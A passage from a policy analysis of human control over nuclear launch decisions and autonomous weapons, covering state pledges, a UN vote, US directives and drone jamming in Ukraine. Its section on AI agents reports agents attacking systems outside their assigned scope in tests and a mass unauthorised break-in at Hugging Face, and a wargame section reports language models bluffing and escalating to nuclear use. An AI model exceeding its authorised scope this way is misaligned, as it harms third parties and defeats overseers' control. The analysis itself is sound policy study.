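| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems |
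| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons |
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, "in all cases" |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| France | 2026 | Refers back to the pledge of August 2022 |
| Pakistan | November 2026 | Decisions on the use of nuclear weapons |

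India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In the most recent statement, Pakistan's ambassador told the Security Council on 24 November that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026).

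The pledges also differ on which humans they mean. Britain promised political control, and the American pledge concerns decisions by the president. The Indian, Pakistani and joint US–Chinese wording would let any general decide. Russia says its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight, which would still allow them to switch on Perimeter.

Russia has also resisted attempts to define human control. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "traceability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. These terms are vague, but a treaty needs some definition of human control, or nobody could tell when a state had broken it.

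### The vote on resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the governments could support a somewhat firmer version of their pledges, resolution 80/23, published as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to tell international forums how they put this into practice, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. The resolution was not legally binding and provided for no inspections.

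The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents, who included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine opponents, so they must have abstained.

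So four governments that had promised some form of human control voted against a demand for it. They may have had reasons other than opposition to human control. The resolution treats human control as a stopgap "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states dislike seeing in resolutions about their arsenals. It also applies to the whole command system, while most of the pledges concern only the decision to use the weapons. This difference in scope is a weaker explanation for the British and French votes, because the two countries' 2022 pledge was nearly as broad as the resolution.

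Britain and France were willing to make the promise in their own words but not on terms set by other states. They apparently objected to something in the nuclear resolution, and its request that states publish doctrines and report on them is a likely reason. They were not simply against the United Nations discussing the subject, since neither voted against or abstained on a wider resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5.

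### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

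If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding goes much further than the one Biden reached with Xi, because it extends to conventional war. But his two statements don't match, since one covers every military decision and the other only major ones, though a nuclear launch would surely count as major. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it includes a human who is only on the loop, monitoring the system and able to intervene.

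The Chinese account is narrower. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he had said much the same at the White House in September. He doesn't mention military decisions in either report, so the claim that China accepted a limit on them comes from one American official.

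VOA reports that neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. They also haven't explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

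Bessent has also worked with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, on a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of threats from AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The dialogue could be useful if an AI system does something its owners didn't intend, but neither side would learn from it who or what authorises the other's launches.

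Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

### Shared fear or a free promise

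Seven governments that agree on very little else about nuclear weapons have made similar pledges, mostly without negotiating them. One explanation is that they may all fear accidental or unauthorised use. China says it wants human control in order to prevent unauthorised actions, and the General Assembly was concerned that AI could make accidental or unauthorised use more likely.

The other explanation is that the states gave up nothing by making the pledges. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. If so, the pledges lacked what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call depth, because they didn't change what anyone did. A year later, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, described the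 American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI tools into their nuclear command systems. Kimball was writing about information-processing tools, which most of the pledges allow.

Both explanations could be true. Perhaps every government feared that AI would launch nuclear weapons without an order, so none wanted to let it launch them at all. In that case, governments had already decided to keep humans in command out of fear, and the pledges only announced that decision.

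Even so, the pledges can't show how strong the fear is. In terms of the earlier model, they suggest that c, the added cost of unordered use, exceeds g, the gain from delegating, when rivals keep humans in command. The argument for a self-enforcing rule holds only if c still exceeds g after a rival has automated, and no government is known to have had to decide whether to delegate in that situation.

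The pledges also do little to build trust. In the model's middle example, a state that secretly delegates expects to lose 14 if its rival keeps humans in command and 21 if its rival also delegates. A cheating state therefore wants its rival to keep humans in command, just as an honest state does, and would make the same promise. The rival can learn almost nothing from the promise about which kind of state it faces.

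A promise is better evidence if breaking it would have consequences for whoever made it, and section 1638 comes closest to being such a promise. A president who wanted to automate launches would have to persuade Congress to change the policy, ignore it openly, or hide a large project from the lawmakers who fund it. Nobody in China has comparable power to make the Party keep a promise in a white paper.

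A government's reason for automating would also affect whether others found out. A leader who wanted to frighten his rivals, as in the scenario Schwartz and Horowitz tested, would have to tell them and so break his pledge in public. One who only wanted to be sure of retaliation could keep the automation secret, as the Soviet Union did.

Governments could make their pledges more informative. Kimball proposes that military officials from nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices. He says these states have not held sustained talks on how to carry out or enforce the principle of human control. This is probably because they value their own secrecy above learning what their rivals do, since they trust each other too little to be sure that a rival's fear would keep humans in command. American officials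 made a similar choice when they declined to share coded locks with China and Pakistan.

### Which states might be the exception

In 2019, before any of the pledges in the table, Horowitz and colleagues argued that countries would be more willing to use risky forms of automation if they feared that an enemy could destroy their ability to retaliate. The earlier model leads to the same conclusion, since a state with a vulnerable arsenal gains more from delegating.

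North Korea fits the prediction best. It has a small arsenal and powerful enemies, and its 2022 law threatens automatic retaliation. It has made no known pledge of human control, and it voted against resolution 80/23. But this supports the prediction only weakly, because the law may refer only to standing orders for officers. North Korea also voted against the wider resolution on military AI, so its vote on 80/23 may be poor evidence of its plans for launch authority.

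Pakistan is an apparent counterexample, since it has urged every nuclear-armed state to accept human control despite facing a stronger neighbour. But in November 2026 its ambassador combined the pledge with a demand that AI "must never be used to target" nuclear command systems, without making the pledge conditional on it. An enemy that could find and destroy Pakistan's command posts would give it the reason to automate that Horowitz and colleagues had in mind. Kimball warns that attacks on nuclear infrastructure with autonomous weapons could also provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. The Indian air force denied at the time that it had hit a suspected nuclear storage site.

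AI could also make states that are secure today more like North Korea. Shanahan warns that a state might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a rival's AI could reliably find its mobile missiles or submarines. Most of the pledges place no limit on this use of AI, so a government could keep its promise and still give its rival a strong reason to automate.

Horowitz and colleagues also worried about uncrewed nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A person could order its launch, as the pledges require, but the torpedo might then spend days underwater, where radio contact is poor and recalling it could be impossible.

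### What a launch pledge leaves to machines

American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning for their use, monitoring world events, helping the president decide, and directing the forces to carry out his decision. The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could let software watch for missiles, judge whether an attack was under way, and draw up possible responses without breaking it.

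Suppose that on a given night in a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and that a warning program detects 99% of real attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%, because nights without an attack are so common that most alarms are false. A president who has heard that the program is "99% accurate" may think he is almost certainly under attack. He would still be the one who authorised any launch.

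The usual protection is to ask for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. If the second system is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises the probability that the attack is real from 9% to about 91%. But if the same AI model interprets the data from both sensors, it may make the same mistake twice, in which case the second alarm would add little evidence even though the president would still see two confirmations.

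People also tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. Shanahan expects this to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. Leaders may also rely on AI without knowing it. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary intelligence systems feed information into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about troop movements, and the summary could end up in a nuclear briefing with no mention of the model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of such models in assessments that support nuclear options.

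Kimball is more concerned about the list of options that a program generates for a commander. The commander still makes the decision, but the program may have left out the cautious or unusual response that a human adviser would have suggested.

The broader American pledge promises a human in the loop for "informing" the president, which should cover some of this, but an analyst who reads the program's output before passing it on might be enough to satisfy it. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept authority over it. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, or it could lead his advisers to expect an answer sooner.

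A pledge to keep AI out of warning systems altogether would also have drawbacks. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, and a better program might have recognised the false alarm that Petrov faced in 1983. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to prefer a narrow pledge, as well as a self-serving one, since it lets them take every military advantage of AI short of launch authority.

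### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

An experiment from King's College London gives some idea of how an AI adviser might reason about nuclear weapons. In his 2026 paper *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. The crises included border disputes, competition for scarce resources and threats to a regime's survival. Each model could choose from many actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. It could also announce one intention and act on another, which let Payne study bluffing.

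The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing. At most, models reduced the level of violence for a while. Nuclear threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

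These results don't show that AI is more warlike than people. The models competed only against each other, so there are no results for human players in the same crises, and people also take risks in war games that they might not take in life. Payne designed the crises to be severe and included nuclear weapons among the options, which probably made their use more likely. The study had only 21 games, and newer models could behave differently. The models also played national leaders with full authority to act, while a real adviser would answer a president's questions and might be told to look for ways out of the crisis.

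The effect of time pressure is more worrying for anyone who would use such a model as an adviser. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. An armed service that tested a model in exercises without deadlines could conclude that its advice was cautious, then get very different advice when missiles were ten minutes away.

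## Autonomous conventional weapons and AI agents

The pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear launches leave out almost every weapon that armies fight with. Governments have much less to fear from these weapons being used without orders, since a small drone that attacks the wrong truck does its owner little harm. They also have a stronger reason to delegate decisions to software, because an enemy can cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator.

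### What a wrong target costs

Armies expect to lose equipment and sometimes to hit unintended targets. The US Army still uses the Patriot missile system, which can fire automatically, even though American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander sends 100 drones to attack tanks. If a person must approve each attack at the last moment, jamming stops most of the drones and 20 hit a tank. If the drones may finish the attack alone, 60 hit a tank and 3 hit something else. Delegation therefore adds 40 tank hits and 3 mistakes, so the commander will delegate unless he thinks avoiding one mistake is worth giving up more than 13 tank hits. If the three mistakes were accidental nuclear strikes, no number of destroyed tanks would make up for them.

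### A drone that loses its operator

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Many are small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. So the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when a strict human-control rule would require someone to confirm the attack.

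Some drones can finish an attack after losing the link to their pilot. While the link still works, the pilot finds a tank on the screen and marks it. A computer on the drone then tracks the marked shape from frame to frame and steers towards it. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot's screen goes blank, but the drone keeps flying and hits the tank. A person chose the target, but in those last seconds nobody could have called off the attack if an ambulance had stopped beside the tank or the software had locked on to a tractor instead.

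The best figures on how often this happens are almost two years old. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one cause. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. She relied heavily on interviews with the drones' users and builders, and the builders have an obvious reason to overstate the gains. She also found that AI-guided drones made up only about 10,000 of the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or 0.5%, though the share has probably grown a good deal since.

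In the best-known case, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route.

Armies can sometimes overcome jamming without handing control to software. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical cable behind them. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags or breaks. The popularity of these drones suggests that armies will keep a pilot in control when they can do so without the attack failing.

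The earlier model left some room for trust between rivals, because a state gained most from delegating when its rival had delegated too. Jamming removes much of it. An enemy's jammer cuts the link between a drone and its pilot whether or not the enemy's own drones have pilots, so the gain from delegating against a rival that keeps humans in command (g1) is already large. Verifying that every enemy drone has a pilot would not restore the link. A ban on jamming would, but an army under attack from drones is unlikely to accept one.

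### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, requires the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

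The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends on who selects the target. The jammed drone that hits a tank its pilot has marked is "semi-autonomous", because it attacks only what an operator chose. If it lost the link before the pilot marked anything and then looked for a tank itself, it would be an "autonomous weapon system". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse these categories, and warns that this could lead to dangerous oversights when forces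 use the weapons.

The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version required armed drones to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no such rule, perhaps because a drone that did this would now count as autonomous and go to the three officials, who could approve it.

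The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. This is close to unordered use, but it depends on what the commander or operator intended, whereas the never side of the dilemma depends on what political leaders ordered. If a colonel deliberately sent a drone to attack across a border without permission, the attack would be unordered but not unintended.

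The directive is also unusually frank about the dilemma, accepting some risk of unintended engagements so that weapons can still carry out their missions. It lists jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and tells designers to minimise failures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean eliminating the risk by never attacking anything. It calls for officials to develop thresholds but sets no numerical limit like the one in a million that American nuclear designers work to for an accidental detonation.

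A weapon must also stop, or get further input from its operator, if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A drone whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so it may continue within those limits but must stop outside them.

Trump's memorandum addresses both sides of the always/never dilemma too. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", while the armed forces must adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers". The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Pakistan refused American locks on its warheads because of a similar worry that an outsider could disable them.

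### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters under a four-star officer to spread drones and robots through the American forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports his complaint that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He wants engineers to work directly with frontline units and to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. That is a sensible way to improve a cheap weapon whose mistakes the military can tolerate, but nobody would test a nuclear command system that way.

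The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gave the Pentagon until 7 January to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to have the command partly working. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs.

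Lawyers and reporters disagree about whether Congress has to approve the new command. Vincent says it needs a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it himself and notify Congress afterwards, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander and the promised budget powers may require legislation. The article also reports that the Army plans to speed up work on several autonomous systems, including weapons, so that units have them by the 2028 fiscal year.

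A less noticed memo may change officers' incentives more. On 28 September Hegseth told the department to approve counter-drone systems faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must now weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, and legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days. Any official who rejects a request, even over safety concerns, must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The Pentagon says the memo doesn't change the rules on using these systems in operations, and many of the systems only detect or jam drones. Still, the memo treats a weapon's late arrival as a failure in its own right, which extends the "always" side of the dilemma to the approval process.

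This suggests that American defence leaders currently fear having too few autonomous weapons more than losing control of them. It does not prove that the Pentagon means to remove people from decisions to kill, since many of the new drones will have pilots.

### Senators who want a law

Some members of Congress don't think the directive is enough. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons (CBS News, *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*). In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026, *Civilian Protection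 in the Age of Military AI*) welcome the Senate's efforts but argue that important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

The defence bill had stalled by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a motion to begin debate in the Senate failed. Staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and Congress must start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. The Senate version would keep people in authority over lethal force, but it would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems much like Hegseth's, which would help the Pentagon buy more of the weapons that test that authority.

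These efforts count somewhat against the idea that the rule enforces itself. Slotkin and Kelly sit on the committee that oversees the armed forces, and they would have little reason to write human authority into law if they trusted the Pentagon's caution to protect it. A statute would be harder to drop than a directive, but a foreign government still couldn't verify whether American units obeyed it.

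### A prisoner's dilemma in A Coruña

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its list of principles, which included human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States and China did not endorse them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters on 5 February that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which also made work on responsible use more urgent.

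His label fits jammed drones better than it fits nuclear launch, because jamming makes g1 large. But the label also applies only if both sides end up worse off than if they had both held back, which is less certain. A country with a smaller army may think that autonomous drones keep it from losing, in which case it would reject a ban even if it trusted its enemy to obey.

Formal talks have moved slowly, and no treaty limiting autonomous weapons is in force. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its mandate was to finish its work by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In a UN committee vote in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution in favour of progress towards rules,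 but the United States and Russia voted against it.

### AI agents that exceed their orders

An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task on a computer with little supervision. Trump's memorandum directs national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay", and many of these models can work as agents. Agents pose a different risk from a drone that misidentifies a tractor, because an agent may understand its task and still take an unauthorised action to complete it.

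On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. That model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

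Agents had already done this outside a simulation. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent research group, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Seven hundred soldiers would be very unlikely to join the same unauthorised attack within a few days.

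The British figures don't measure the chance that a military system would disobey, because the institute had removed protections that the released model has and the attacks took place in a simulation. The newer model may also have scored higher partly because it was better at completing attacks. But the increase casts doubt on the assumption that better machines are safer to trust. The earlier formal model treated improvement as a fall in c, the added cost of unordered use. If more capable agents are also more likely to exceed their orders, or do more damage when they do, c could rise for a time as the technology advances, and governments would have a stronger reason to keep people in command.

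No armed force is publicly known to have changed its policy because of these failures, though some could have tightened their rules in secret. Hegseth signed his counter-drone memo on the day of the British report and announced the new command two days later. The Pentagon did adopt one relevant safeguard that month. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must now review and approve any change AI makes to code that affects security or safety. The rule took effect on 8 September, before the British report, and the article does not connect it to the Hugging Face attack. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November might owe something to the year's incidents, but neither government has said so.

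Directive 3000.09 wouldn't cover an agent of this kind even if the Pentagon enforced it strictly, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an American drone that chooses its own targets, but not a program that chooses which computers to attack. In 2026, the clearest sacrifice made for the sake of control was OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch. That shows that a company feared losing control, but the argument for a self-enforcing rule depends on governments fearing it.

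### Many small delegations

Humans can lose control gradually, through a series of decisions that each save time and add little risk. For example, an officer lets drones finish an attack after jamming begins. Another uses software to rank targets because there are too many to study, which the directive counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator still selects the target. A third has an agent assign drones to the top-ranked targets. A base commander switches on a defensive system that doesn't need senior review. After all these steps, the people still involved may be approving the only option the software has left them.

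The risks also add up. Suppose an army makes 5,000 delegated attacks a week near the border of a nuclear-armed rival, and 1% hit the wrong target. Suppose each wrong hit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a much larger war. For a commander deciding about a single drone, the added risk is 1 in 100,000, which he could reasonably ignore when his soldiers are under fire. Over a year the army would make 2,600 such mistakes, and the chance that at least one of them started the larger war would be about 93%. (The numbers are invented, and a real army would probably change its procedures after the first few hundred mistakes.)

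One faulty update could also send forty drones to the wrong place in the same hour. That would look like the start of an offensive to a rival that might have disregarded forty mistakes spread over a year.

Reviewing weapons individually can miss this, because the danger lies in how they work together. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would at least make someone responsible for assessing the combined effect of all the delegations. It would also be a heavy burden, since the chain's software may change every few weeks and several armed services may own different parts of it.

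Cheap drones can also reach nuclear forces, as Ukraine demonstrated when its leaders ordered an attack on Russian bombers. If a drone that had lost its link hit a nuclear bomber by mistake, the bomber's owner would see the same wreckage as after a deliberate attack and would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether a war on its nuclear forces had begun. The country that sent the drone could still have kept every promise it had made about nuclear launch.
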